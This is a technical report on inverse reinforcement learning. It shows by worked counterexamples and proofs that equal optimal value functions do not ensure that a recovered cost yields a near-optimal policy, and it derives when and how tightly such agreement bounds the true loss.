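# Whether agreement of optimal value functions shows that a recovered cost yields a near-optimal policy

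## Recovered costs, optimal value functions and what the comparison is meant to show

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the cost function an agent is minimising from a record of its behaviour. A cost function assigns a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function and an algorithm searches for behaviour with a low total cost. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives typical cases of the inverse problem: economists with records of workers choosing between job offers, health researchers with records of physicians' treatment decisions, and engineers with recordings of expert pilots. In each case, the data contain states, actions and next states, but no costs.

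Researchers sometimes want to recover an unknown cost because it is interesting in itself, as in models of human and animal behaviour, and sometimes as a step towards reproducing what the expert does, as Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) explain in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*. When the aim is to reproduce behaviour, a recovered cost is useful only if optimising it yields a good policy.

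In a small test environment, an experimenter who knows the true cost can check a recovered cost by comparing the optimal value functions under the two costs. An optimal value function gives the lowest achievable total cost from each state, so agreement seems to be good evidence that the recovered cost has captured the task. Exactly what agreement shows depends on a few definitions that are easy to confuse.

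### Costs, policies and values

A finite Markov decision process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition law P, a cost function c and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, incurs cost c(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A cost incurred t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t.

A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value function is the expected discounted total cost of following it from a given starting state s:

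V^π_c(s) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The subscript matters because the same policy has a different value function under a different cost. The optimal value function V*_c(s) is the lowest value any policy can achieve from s under c. In a finite process, at least one policy achieves this value from every state, and such a policy is optimal for c.

Suppose the agent takes action a once and acts optimally from then on. The expected total is

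Q*_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*_c(s′), summing over next states s′,

and the Bellman optimality equation links the two functions: V*_c(s) = min over a of Q*_c(s, a). Exactly one function V*_c solves this equation, so each cost has exactly one optimal value function even when it has many optimal policies. That uniqueness is part of the check's appeal. A greedy policy takes, in every state, an action that attains the minimum, and the greedy policies are the ones that are optimal from every state.

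The difference Q*_c(s, a) − V*_c(s) is the excess cost of taking action a once in state s and acting optimally afterwards, compared with acting optimally from the start. It is never negative, and it is zero for optimal actions.

Much of the literature maximises rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed, whereas this report minimises costs. It also uses the advantage, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define as Q minus V. For an optimal policy, the advantage is the excess cost with its sign reversed. The condition in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) that an optimal policy has no positive advantage anywhere therefore means that no excess cost is negative. Values from different papers may also be on different scales. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*,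 multiply every value by 1 − γ, whereas Kamoutsi and colleagues leave values unnormalised, as this report does.

### A two-state environment

An environment small enough to solve by hand illustrates these definitions. It has two states, L and R, and two actions, stay and move. Staying always keeps the agent in its current state, and moving always takes it to the other. The discount factor is γ = 0.9. The true cost c is 1 in L and 0 in R, whatever the action.

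An agent in R can stay there forever at zero cost, and no cost is negative, so V*_c(R) = 0. An agent in L incurs a cost of 1 on the first step whether it stays or moves. If it moves to R and remains there, its total cost is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. If it stays once and then moves, the total is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. So V*_c(L) = 1, and the optimal policy is to leave L and remain in R.

Staying in L has an excess cost of 1.9 − 1 = 0.9. Leaving R costs 0 now and puts the agent in L, so its excess cost is also 0.9. A single mistake therefore adds little to the total cost, but an agent that stays in L for ever has a total discounted cost of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. This is 9 more than the optimum, and the difference is the discounted sum of the excess costs at each step, 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ….

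### Why many costs fit the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst knows the process but not its cost, and has either the expert's policy or a set of trajectories from it. The task is to find a cost ĉ for which the expert's policy is optimal, and a great many costs meet this condition. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They called the large size of this set degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for every algorithm they proposed. The corresponding set of costs is the inverse feasible set.

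Translated into costs, the membership test in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is that ĉ belongs to the set exactly when, under ĉ, every action the expert takes has zero excess cost and no other action does better. The expert's policy is the only optimal one if all the other actions are strictly worse. If some of them tie, an algorithm that optimises ĉ may return another optimal policy, one that the expert never followed.

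Suppose an expert in the two-state environment leaves L and remains in R. The true cost c fits this behaviour, and so does 2c, because doubling every cost does not change how policies compare. The zero cost also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Gammelli and colleagues give the zero reward as their example of a solution that encodes no preference, and any constant cost has the same defect. A cost is trivial if all policies have the same value function under it.

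A less obvious family comes from potential shaping, which replaces c(s, a) with c(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel, leaving only −Φ at the starting state. Every policy's value from s therefore shifts by the same amount, and the optimal policies don't change. The shaped cost can still look nothing like the original. With Φ(L) = −2 and Φ(R) = 0, it is 3 for leaving L, 1.2 for staying there, and −1.8 for leaving R. The optimal policy is still to leave L and remain in R, though someone reading those numbers might well guess that L is the better state. Leaving R reduces the total cost by 1.8, but getting back adds more than that.

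More trajectories would not remove this ambiguity, since the examples above already assume the expert's full policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) links the ambiguity partly to the small number of trajectories that a learner usually gets. But the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, an observation that *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces to a 1998 paper by Russell. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) makes the same point about exact knowledge of the expert's policy.

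Algorithms therefore need an extra rule for choosing one cost from the set. Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward that separates the expert's policy from competing policies as much as possible. Kamoutsi and colleagues add a normalisation constraint that excludes constant costs, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) fixes the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. Junca and Leiva look for the cost nearest to a prior guess. Any of these rules may be sensible, but the expert's behaviour does not prove that the chosen cost is the one the expert had, so experimenters want an independent check.

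### Three quantities

Let π̂ be the induced policy, meaning a policy that is optimal for the recovered cost ĉ. Three value functions are then in play:

- V*_ĉ, the best achievable value under the recovered cost;
- V*_c, the best achievable value under the true cost;
- V^π̂_c, what the induced policy really costs, with the true cost doing the counting.

The check compares V*_ĉ with V*_c, but whether π̂ is near-optimal depends on the true loss V^π̂_c − V*_c, often called regret. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because π̂ attains V*_ĉ. However, it attains that value under the recovered cost ĉ, while the agent incurs the true cost c.

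The costs from the previous examples show how much the three quantities can differ. The values below are for an agent starting in L, since all three quantities are zero in R in every row.

| Recovered cost ĉ | Induced policy π̂ | V*_ĉ(L) | V*_c(L) | V^π̂_c(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Always stay | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 2c | Leave L, remain in R | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| c shaped with Φ(L) = −2, Φ(R) = 0 | Leave L, remain in R | 3 | 1 | 1 |

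The optimal values differ by 1 in the first row and by 1 in the second, yet the true loss is 9 in the first and zero in the second. The third row has the largest disagreement and a perfect policy. So a failed check does not show that the recovered cost is a bad one to optimise. (The zero cost has other optimal policies too, including the expert's own, and the 10 depends on the algorithm happening to return "always stay".)

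Researchers have good reasons to evaluate recovered costs by their true loss. Arora and Doshi explain that the distance between the learned and true rewards is a poor test, since rescaling a reward does not change its optimal policy, while two rewards that differ in only a few places can produce very different behaviour. Counting the states where the learned and true policies agree can also mislead, because one wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task while barely changing the count. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.85 between true and recovered rewards on a 16 × 16 grid and matching actions in 94% of states. The actions therefore differ in about fifteen states, and these figures do not show how much those states matter. Arora and Doshi settle on the difference between the value functions of the expert's policy and the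 learned policy, both under the true reward. When the expert is optimal, that difference is the true loss. Its average over starting states is the expected value difference that experimenters report.

The same standard appears in apprenticeship learning, where the recovered cost is only a means to performing as well as the expert. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but they still promise performance close to the expert's as measured by that unknown reward. An inventory experiment by Junca and Leiva shows that a badly wrong cost parameter can do limited damage to the policy. The true cost of holding a unit of stock was 0.5, and their method recovered 2.3 from a suboptimal expert and a rough prior guess. The learned policy matched the optimal one except in the five fullest of the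 sixteen inventory levels, where it ordered one or two units.

### The question, stated exactly

Suppose first that the optimal value functions agree exactly, so V*_ĉ(s) = V*_c(s) in every state s. Does it follow that V^π̂_c(s) = V*_c(s) in every state s, for every policy π̂ that is optimal for ĉ? The question covers every optimal policy because ĉ may have several, and agreement may not determine which one an algorithm returns.

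Numerical work rarely gives exact agreement, so the question also has an approximate version. Suppose that V*_ĉ and V*_c differ by at most ε in every state. Is there a bound on the true loss that shrinks to zero as ε does, and that an experimenter could state in terms of ε, γ and known features of the environment? The bound would have to be small to be useful. If the true cost always lies between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, so a guarantee of "at most 10" would be true of any policy. In the two-state environment, the worst possible loss is 9.

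A line of algebra shows where the difficulty sits. In each state,

V^π̂_c − V*_c = (V^π̂_c − V*_ĉ) + (V*_ĉ − V*_c).

The check measures the second bracket. Because π̂ is optimal for ĉ, V*_ĉ is also the value of π̂ under ĉ, so the first bracket is the gap between the induced policy's true cost and its cost under ĉ. Computing the two optimal value functions does not give this gap. The check therefore shows that π̂ is near-optimal only if a small second bracket forces the first to be small as well.

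## Proofs that equal optimal value functions leave the policy open

Exact agreement of the optimal value functions does not make the induced policy near-optimal. One state and two actions are enough for a counterexample.

### One state, two actions

Let a and b be the two actions, both of which return the agent to the same state, and let γ = 0.9. The true cost is 1 for a and 2 for b. Suppose the recovered cost swaps these values, so that ĉ(a) = 2 and ĉ(b) = 1.

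Under c, the optimal policy always takes a, for a total cost of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Under ĉ, the optimal policy always takes b, and the total cost is again 10. So V*_c and V*_ĉ are equal in the only state. But the true cost of b is 2 per step, so the policy induced by ĉ has a true total cost of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Its true loss is 10, the largest of any policy in this environment.

Tie-breaking can't help, because b is strictly better than a under ĉ and "always b" is the only optimal policy. No function of γ alone bounds the loss, either. If the more expensive action costs 1 + k instead of 2 under each cost, both optimal values are still 10 and the loss is k/(1 − γ), or 10k. This also answers the approximate version of the question, at least if ĉ may be any function of state and action, because the loss can be as large as the environment allows even when ε = 0.

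Two costs can have the same optimal value function but different optimal policies because the Bellman optimality equation takes a minimum over actions. V*_c(s) depends on the value of the best action in s, and under another cost a different action can attain the same value.

### What agreement removes from the loss

The part of the true loss that the check doesn't measure, V^π̂_c − V*_ĉ, compares one policy under two costs. The policy visits the same states and takes the same actions with the same probabilities whichever cost does the counting, so only the prices differ:

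V^π̂_c(s) − V*_c(s) = [V*_ĉ(s) − V*_c(s)] + E_π̂[ Σ γ^t (c(s_t, a_t) − ĉ(s_t, a_t)) ], where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, … and s₀ = s.

The expectation is over the paths that π̂ produces, so the sum is the amount by which ĉ understates the true cost of π̂'s actions. When the optimal value functions agree, the square bracket is zero, but the sum is unaffected. In the one-state example, ĉ understates the cost of b by 1 at every step, which adds up to the loss of 10.

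The identity also explains the losses from the three recovered costs tried earlier in the two-state environment, where staying in L costs 1 a step and R is free. For an agent that starts in L, the zero cost makes the optimal value 1 too low and the total cost of "always stay" 10 too low, so the loss is −1 + 10 = 9. The cost 2c makes both the optimal value and the cost of moving out of L 1 too high, so the errors cancel and the loss is 0. With the shaped cost, the two errors are each 2 in size and also cancel.

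Errors cannot cancel in this way when the optimal values agree in every state. Q*_c(s, a) − Q*_ĉ(s, a) then equals c(s, a) − ĉ(s, a), because the terms for the next state are equal. For any action that π̂ takes, Q*_ĉ(s, a) equals V*_ĉ(s), which equals V*_c(s). So ĉ understates the cost of that action by Q*_c(s, a) − V*_c(s), which is its true excess cost. This is never negative, so every mistake adds to the loss and no later step offsets it.

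The loss equals the discounted sum of excess costs whether or not the optimal value functions agree. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proves this for rewards and for any pair of policies. In the proof, each advantage is the reward plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. In the discounted sum along a path, the value terms cancel in pairs, leaving the difference between the two policies' values.

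### Every cost has two independent parts

The one-state example might look like a freak of a very small environment, but the same thing happens in every finite decision process that offers a choice of actions. The proof rests on a way of splitting a cost in two. Any cost c has the form

c(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + e(s, a),

where V is a function of the state, e is never negative, and in each state e is zero for at least one action. The expectation is over the next state s′ after action a. Each cost has exactly one such pair (V, e), and each pair belongs to exactly one cost.

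To find a pair, take V = V*_c and let e be the excess cost, Q*_c(s, a) − V*_c(s). Rearranging the definition of Q*_c gives the equation above. By the Bellman optimality equation, e is zero for at least one action in each state.

To see that there is no other pair, suppose some V and e satisfy the equation, and rewrite it as

c(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] = V(s) + e(s, a).

Taking the minimum over actions on both sides reduces the right-hand side to V(s), because e is nonnegative and equals zero for at least one action in each state. So V(s) is the minimum over a of c(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], which is the Bellman optimality equation for c. Its only solution is V*_c, so V = V*_c and e must be the excess cost.

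Conversely, we can construct a cost by choosing any function V of the state and any non-negative e that is zero for at least one action in each state, then adding the pieces together. Taking the same minimum shows that V is the optimal value function for this cost and that the optimal actions are those where e is zero. Since V and e can be chosen independently, the optimal values and the optimal policies do not restrict each other.

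So for any function V and any deterministic policy π, some cost has V as its optimal value function and π as its only optimal policy. Setting e to 0 for the action π takes in each state and to 1 for every other action gives such a cost. If V is the true V*_c, this cost passes the check perfectly, even when π is the worst policy available.

The table gives a recovered cost built in this way for each of the four deterministic policies in the two-state environment. All four costs have the correct optimal values, 1 in L and 0 in R, and each has the listed policy as its only optimal policy.

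| Induced policy | ĉ(L, move) | ĉ(L, stay) | ĉ(R, stay) | ĉ(R, move) | True loss from L | True loss from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave L, remain in R | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Always move | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | −0.9 | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| Stay in L, leave R | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 | 9 | 9 |

With n states and k actions, a cost consists of nk numbers. Agreement of the optimal values imposes n equations on them, which leaves n(k − 1) degrees of freedom, all in e. A grid of 256 states with four actions gives 256 equations for 1,024 numbers.

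Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use nearly the same construction for the opposite purpose. They ask how far a reward can change while the optimal policies stay the same. Their answer is a class of changes they call optimality-preserving transformations. A reward R₂ comes from R₁ in this way if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

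E[R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every action,

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. They prove that Ψ has to be the optimal value function of R₂, by the same appeal to the Bellman equation. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, explains the definition as letting one "pick an arbitrary new value function" and then adjust the reward to respect it. Skalse and colleagues hold the optimal actions fixed and vary the values, whereas a value check holds the values fixed and lets the optimal actions vary.

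The arguments above assume that a cost may depend freely on the action. If costs are restricted, equal optimal value functions can be enough to show that a recovered cost yields a near-optimal policy. For the class of rewards it studies, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that different reward functions always have different optimal value functions, whereas the one-state example shows that different unrestricted costs can share one.

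### A cost with the right values and no preferences

The extreme case is e = 0 everywhere. What remains is the cost

V*_c(s) − γE[V*_c(s′)],

which has the true optimal value function and makes every action in every state optimal. In the two-state environment it is 1 for leaving L, 0.1 for staying there, 0 for staying in R and −0.9 for leaving R.

These numbers make sense if V*_c is thought of as a debt. An agent owes 1 in L and nothing in R. Leaving L costs 1, which pays off the debt. Staying in L costs 0.1, one step's interest on the debt, and an agent that moves from R to L receives 0.9, the discounted value of its new debt. Every path from L therefore has a total discounted cost of 1. An agent that never leaves L incurs 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 under this cost but 10 under the true one, so the loss is 9.

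This cost is trivial in the sense defined earlier, since all policies share one value function. Every trivial cost has this form. If all policies have the value function V, then taking any action once and following any policy afterwards must also have value V(s), so the action must cost V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. Equivalently, the trivial costs are the potential-shaped versions of the zero cost, with Φ = −V. The zero cost failed the value check in L by 1. Shaping it with Φ = −V*_c makes its optimal value function equal to V*_c but adds no information about which actions to take.

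An algorithm could still break the ties correctly, but the good policy would then come from the tie-breaking rule, not from the recovered cost. A tiny change in the cost can also settle the ties either way. Raising the trivial cost by 0.001 for leaving L and for leaving R makes "always stay" the only optimal policy, with a loss of 9 from L. Raising it instead by 0.001 for staying in L and for leaving R makes the correct policy the only optimal one. Both versions have exactly the true optimal values, and they differ by at most 0.001 in any entry. So if a recovered cost is close to trivial, estimation error can decide the policy without the value check revealing a problem.

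Every trivial cost, like the zero cost, belongs to the inverse feasible set of any expert. So knowing what the expert did doesn't exclude this failure unless something also rules out ties.

### The same freedom with randomised policies

Much of inverse reinforcement learning avoids ties and sudden switches between actions by assuming that the agent randomises. In the entropy-regularised problem, the agent minimises the expected discounted sum of c(s, a) + λ log π(a | s), where λ is a positive number and π(a | s) is the probability of taking a in s. The logarithm is negative for any probability below 1, so randomising lowers the second term's contribution to the sum. The optimal policy gives every action some probability, with less for actions that have a higher expected cost.

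One might hope that such a smooth problem would tie the values and the policy together. It doesn't. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v of the state, and any policy π̄ that gives every action a positive probability, exactly one reward has v as its regularised optimal value function and π̄ as its optimal policy. With the signs reversed, the corresponding cost is

ĉ(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − λ log π̄(a | s).

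This is the earlier split with e replaced by −λ log π̄(a | s), which is never negative and is large for actions that the policy rarely takes. The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 serves the same purpose as the earlier zero in each state.

The proof is short. Cao and colleagues start from the reward in the theorem, compute its regularised optimal value function, and let g(s) be the difference between that function and v, divided by λ. The regularised Bellman equation then becomes

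exp(g(s)) = Σ π̄(a | s) exp(γE[g(s′)]), summing over actions.

At the state where g is smallest, Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, shows that g is at least γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the smallest value of g can't be negative. At the state where g is largest, the same inequality, used as an upper bound, shows that g is at most γ times itself, so the largest value can't be positive. Hence g is zero everywhere and v is the optimal value function. The formula for the optimal policy then gives π̄, and solving that formula for the reward shows that the reward is unique.

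Cao and colleagues are interested in an observer who knows the policy and wants the reward. For that observer the theorem is bad news, because v could be anything. They also give a count of unknowns, in which the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers and the n values of v are missing. An experimenter who compares value functions has the opposite problem. The comparison supplies the n values, and the n(k − 1) numbers that make up the policy are missing. (As Cao and colleagues note, Magnac and Thesmar published a similar result in 2002, with a different way of randomising.)

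The one-state environment shows that the problem remains even when randomising removes the ties. Let λ = 1 and v = 10, and let the expert take a with probability 0.9. The formula gives a true cost of about 1.11 for a and 3.30 for b. Swapping the two costs leaves the regularised optimal value at exactly 10, but the optimal policy now takes b with probability 0.9. Under the true cost with the same entropy term, that policy has a value of about 27.6, which is 17.6 above the optimum.

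### A method that recovers the two parts separately

Some algorithms recover the action preferences and the state-dependent part separately. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers the action preferences first. Most methods alternate between adjusting a reward and re-optimising a policy for it, which is slow. This one runs each of its three stages once, using only recorded data, and in most settings trains two to three times faster than the fastest competing method.

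The method first trains a diffusion policy, a model that turns random noise into expert-like actions through small corrections. The model learns the gradient of the log-probability of expert actions, which is how that log-probability changes as the action changes slightly. For an entropy-regularised expert, this gradient, once adjusted for a known reference policy, is proportional to the gradient of the optimal Q function. (Q and V here are reward values, to be maximised.) Chen and colleagues fit a function Q̂ to these gradients and add a training term that keeps Q̂ higher at the expert's actions than at nearby alternatives.

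Matching gradients with respect to the action doesn't determine the level of Q in a state, because adding any function b(s) to Q̂(s, a) leaves those gradients unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove that exact matching recovers Q up to such an offset, so their method needs a separate stage to choose b. This stage keeps the implied rewards small along recorded transitions, penalizes large offsets, and uses the fact that Q must be zero in absorbing states, where the task is over. A final stage computes the reward as Q minus γ times the value of the next state.

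In exact theory, the choice of the offset b does not affect the optimal policies. Adding b to Q̂ also adds b to the value function, so the reward changes by b(s) − γb(s′), which is potential shaping with Φ = −b. A wrong offset would still invalidate any comparison of value functions.

Yet when Chen and colleagues removed the offset, performance fell on all the tasks they tried: simulated mazes, a robot arm in a kitchen, a robot hand turning a pen, and a block-pushing task. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the result concerns learning with approximations. The method clips and normalises the implied rewards before fitting a network to them, and clipping does not preserve shaping. In tasks that end, shaping is also harmless only if the potential is zero at terminal states, a condition that Skalse and colleagues include in their definition. Clipping or a nonzero terminal potential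 could explain the drop, and so could the difficulty of fitting a badly scaled target.

For the mazes and the kitchen, Chen and colleagues judge a recovered reward by training a new policy on it and counting successes in the original environment, which is close to measuring the true loss. They also report an average Pearson correlation of 0.77 between their method's recovered rewards and the true ones over six tasks, the highest of the nine methods compared. Taken alone, such a correlation would be weak evidence about the policy. In the two-state environment, the trivial cost contains no preferences, yet its correlation with the true cost across the four state–action pairs is 0.74.

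### Disagreement with a perfect policy

A good policy doesn't require agreement either, as doubling and shaping the true cost in the two-state environment showed. Potential shaping replaces V by V − Φ and leaves e unchanged, so it preserves the optimal policies, a result that Skalse and colleagues credit to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). Since Φ is arbitrary, shaping can turn the true optimal value function into any other function of the state without changing which actions are optimal. Adding a constant to every cost is a special case of shaping. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every cost raises every value by 10.

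Multiplying a cost by a positive number m multiplies both V and e by m, so e keeps the same zeros. The optimal values then differ from the true ones by (m − 1)V*_c, which can be arbitrarily large, while the true loss remains zero.

A natural potential is Φ = V*_c, which removes the value part and leaves only the excess cost. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the reward version, where someone uses the optimal advantage function as if it were the reward, and proves that this does not change the optimal policies. The paper calls the resulting reward highly shaped. An agent no longer needs to look ahead, because the immediate cost of each action already includes the action's later consequences.

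In the two-state environment, this cost is 0 for leaving L, 0.9 for staying in L, 0 for staying in R and 0.9 for leaving R. Both this cost and the zero cost have an optimal value of zero in each state, so they get the same score in the value check, an error of 1 in L. However, the right policy is the only optimal policy under the first cost, while the zero cost makes every policy optimal, including one with a loss of 9.

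Skalse and colleagues list which changes to a reward leave various objects unchanged. Their table does not include the optimal value function, but the missing entry follows from the split. The table below restates the relevant results for costs that depend on the state and action, to help identify what an experimenter would have to compare instead of optimal value functions.

| What c and ĉ have in common | Value part V | Excess cost e | Do the optimal policies agree? |
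|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Q function | Same | Same | Yes |
| Optimal value function | Same | Free | Not in general |
| Excess cost of every action | Free | Same | Yes |
| Ranking of all policies | Free | Same up to a positive factor | Yes |
| Set of optimal policies | Free | Same zeros | Yes |

Two costs with the same optimal Q function are identical, because c(s, a) equals Q*_c(s, a) minus the discounted expected minimum of Q*_c in the next state. The entry on rankings comes from Skalse, who proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling. For rewards that also depend on the next state, the theorem also allows reward to move between an action's possible next states, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Moving reward this way changes neither the optimal values nor the policies in a fixed environment.

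## Conditions under which agreement does bound the true loss

In every counterexample so far, the recovered cost differs from the true cost in how it assigns costs to the actions in a state, but the minimum total cost is the same. This cannot happen if both costs depend only on the state, so agreement of the optimal value functions is then strong evidence about the policy.

### Costs that depend only on the state

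Suppose c(s) and ĉ(s) depend only on the state in which the agent acts, and both problems have the same known P and γ. The minimum in the Bellman optimality equation then involves only future values, so the equation rearranges to

c(s) = V*_c(s) − γ min over a of E[V*_c(s′)].

The right-hand side depends only on the optimal value function and the transition law. So if V*_ĉ and V*_c agree in every state, ĉ and c are the same cost, and any policy optimal for one is optimal for the other. In the two-state environment, for example, V*_c is 1 in L and 0 in R, and the agent can reach R from either state, so the formula gives the true costs, 1 in L and 0 in R.

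The argument also covers costs whose action-dependent part the analyst already knows. Let the cost be u(s) + k(s, a), where k might be the fuel that each action uses and only u has to be inferred. Then

u(s) = V*(s) − min over a of { k(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)] },

and equal optimal value functions again mean equal costs. Randomised policies don't spoil the result either. For an entropy-regularised agent, Cao and colleagues need both the policy and the value function to fix the reward. With a state-only cost, the value function is enough, because the regularised Bellman equation also has c(s) as its only unknown.

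State-only costs are common in inverse reinforcement learning, though usually for other reasons. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) recommends them as more likely to predict good behaviour when the environment's dynamics change. They also let the paper's algorithm learn from trajectories that record states but no actions.

The restriction to state-only costs has to apply to the recovered cost ĉ as well as the true cost c. In the two-state environment, the true cost depends only on the state, but action-dependent recovered costs with the same optimal values could induce any of the four deterministic policies. An experimenter who knows that the true cost is state-only therefore cannot apply this result if the algorithm could have returned an action-dependent cost.

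A state-only cost must also depend on the state in which the agent acts, not the one it enters. Suppose each step costs 1 if it ends in L and 0 if it ends in R. The agent can move to R from either state, so the optimal values are 0 in both. A recovered cost that swaps these two numbers also has optimal values of 0, but its optimal policy always moves to L, which gives a true loss of 10. Many grid worlds assign reward for entering a square, so the two kinds of cost are easy to confuse.

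### Approximate agreement

Now let the two optimal value functions differ by at most ε in every state, with both costs still state-only. Fix a state s, let b be the action that π̂ takes there, and let a be an action that is optimal under c. Since ĉ(s) is the same for both actions, π̂ prefers b only because of where it leads:

E_b[V*_ĉ(s′)] ≤ E_a[V*_ĉ(s′)],

where the subscript gives the action. Replacing ĉ(s) by c(s) would not alter this choice. So π̂ is greedy for V*_ĉ in the true problem, meaning that it picks the best action under the true immediate cost when V*_ĉ stands in for the true future cost.

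Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, studied this kind of policy and proved that small errors in a learned value function cannot lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. Their bound tightens an earlier one by Bertsekas by a factor of γ.

To prove it here, replace V*_ĉ by V*_c on both sides of the inequality. Each replacement changes an expectation by at most ε, so

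E_b[V*_c(s′)] ≤ E_a[V*_c(s′)] + 2ε.

Multiplying by γ and adding c(s) gives Q*_c(s, b) ≤ V*_c(s) + 2γε. In other words, no action that π̂ takes has a true excess cost above 2γε. The true loss is the discounted sum of those excess costs, and therefore

V^π̂_c(s) − V*_c(s) ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ) in every state s.

Singh and Yee instead finish by considering the state with the largest loss. That loss is at most 2γε plus γ times itself, which gives the same bound. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) extends the bound to risk-averse agents, which replace the expected future value with a more cautious summary of the possible future values. The argument still holds because adding ε to every future value raises that summary by exactly ε.

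*Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023), a set of lecture notes, calls the bound quite likely loose, but it is exact for some costs. In the two-state environment, suppose the recovered cost is 0.05 in both states. Its optimal value is then 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 in both states, while the true optimal values are 1 and 0, so ε = 0.5 and the bound is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5/0.1 = 9. Because the recovered cost is constant, every policy is optimal under it, including "always stay", whose true loss starting from L is exactly 9.

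The example also works without the tie. If the recovered cost of L falls from 0.05 to 0.049, going to L and staying there becomes the only optimal policy. The loss is still 9, and the bound rises only to 9.18. So no tighter bound in terms of ε and γ alone is possible at γ = 0.9. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that other researchers have proved tighter bounds that require smoothness assumptions about the process.

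The bound multiplies ε by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 18 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99. If true costs lie between 0 and 1, no policy's loss can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2γ). At γ = 0.99, optimal values can be anywhere between 0 and 100, and they have to agree to within about 0.5 before the bound rules anything out. Two value functions that differ by slightly more than that could easily look identical on a plot.

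A policy can fail completely at its task and still have a tiny loss. Singh and Yee give the example of a task whose only aim is to reach a goal. If the goal is 50 steps away, the reward for reaching it is 1, and γ = 0.9, then the best policy has a value of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, at the start. An agent that never sets off therefore has a loss of only about 0.005.

Singh and Yee also point out that ε is usually unknown, because it depends on the true optimal value function. An experimenter can compute ε in a small test environment, but one who knows c and P can also compute V^π̂_c, and so the true loss, by solving one set of linear equations. The bound is more useful for interpreting other people's results, when a paper reports how closely the value functions agree but nothing about the policy.

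### Offsets, scales and states that hardly matter

A policy can be near-optimal even when ε is large. Adding the same constant to V*_ĉ in every state leaves the greedy actions unchanged, so the bound can use the spread of V*_ĉ − V*_c (its largest value minus its smallest) in place of 2ε. Multiplying the cost by a positive constant also leaves the greedy actions unchanged. For the recovered cost 2c in the two-state environment, ε is 1 and the bound is 18, twice the worst possible loss. Halving the recovered cost before computing ε reduces the bound to zero, which is the true loss.

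In *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (2024), Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues develop this idea for the more general problem of planning with an approximate model, whose cost and transition law may both be wrong. They rescale and shift the true cost before comparing it with the approximate cost, and choose the scale and shift that give the tightest bound.

Bozkurt and colleagues also weight states by stock level. In their test problem, a warehouse's stock can range from −500 (unfilled orders) to 500, and the approximate model has errors in its holding cost and demand. Under the policy from that model, the stock soon settles between −8 and 2. A bound based on the largest error in any state depends heavily on stock levels in the hundreds, which rarely occur. Bozkurt and colleagues instead divide each error by a weight w(s) that grows with the surplus or shortage, then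 multiply by w(s) again to get the bound for a given state. This makes the bound much tighter at the stock levels that usually occur.

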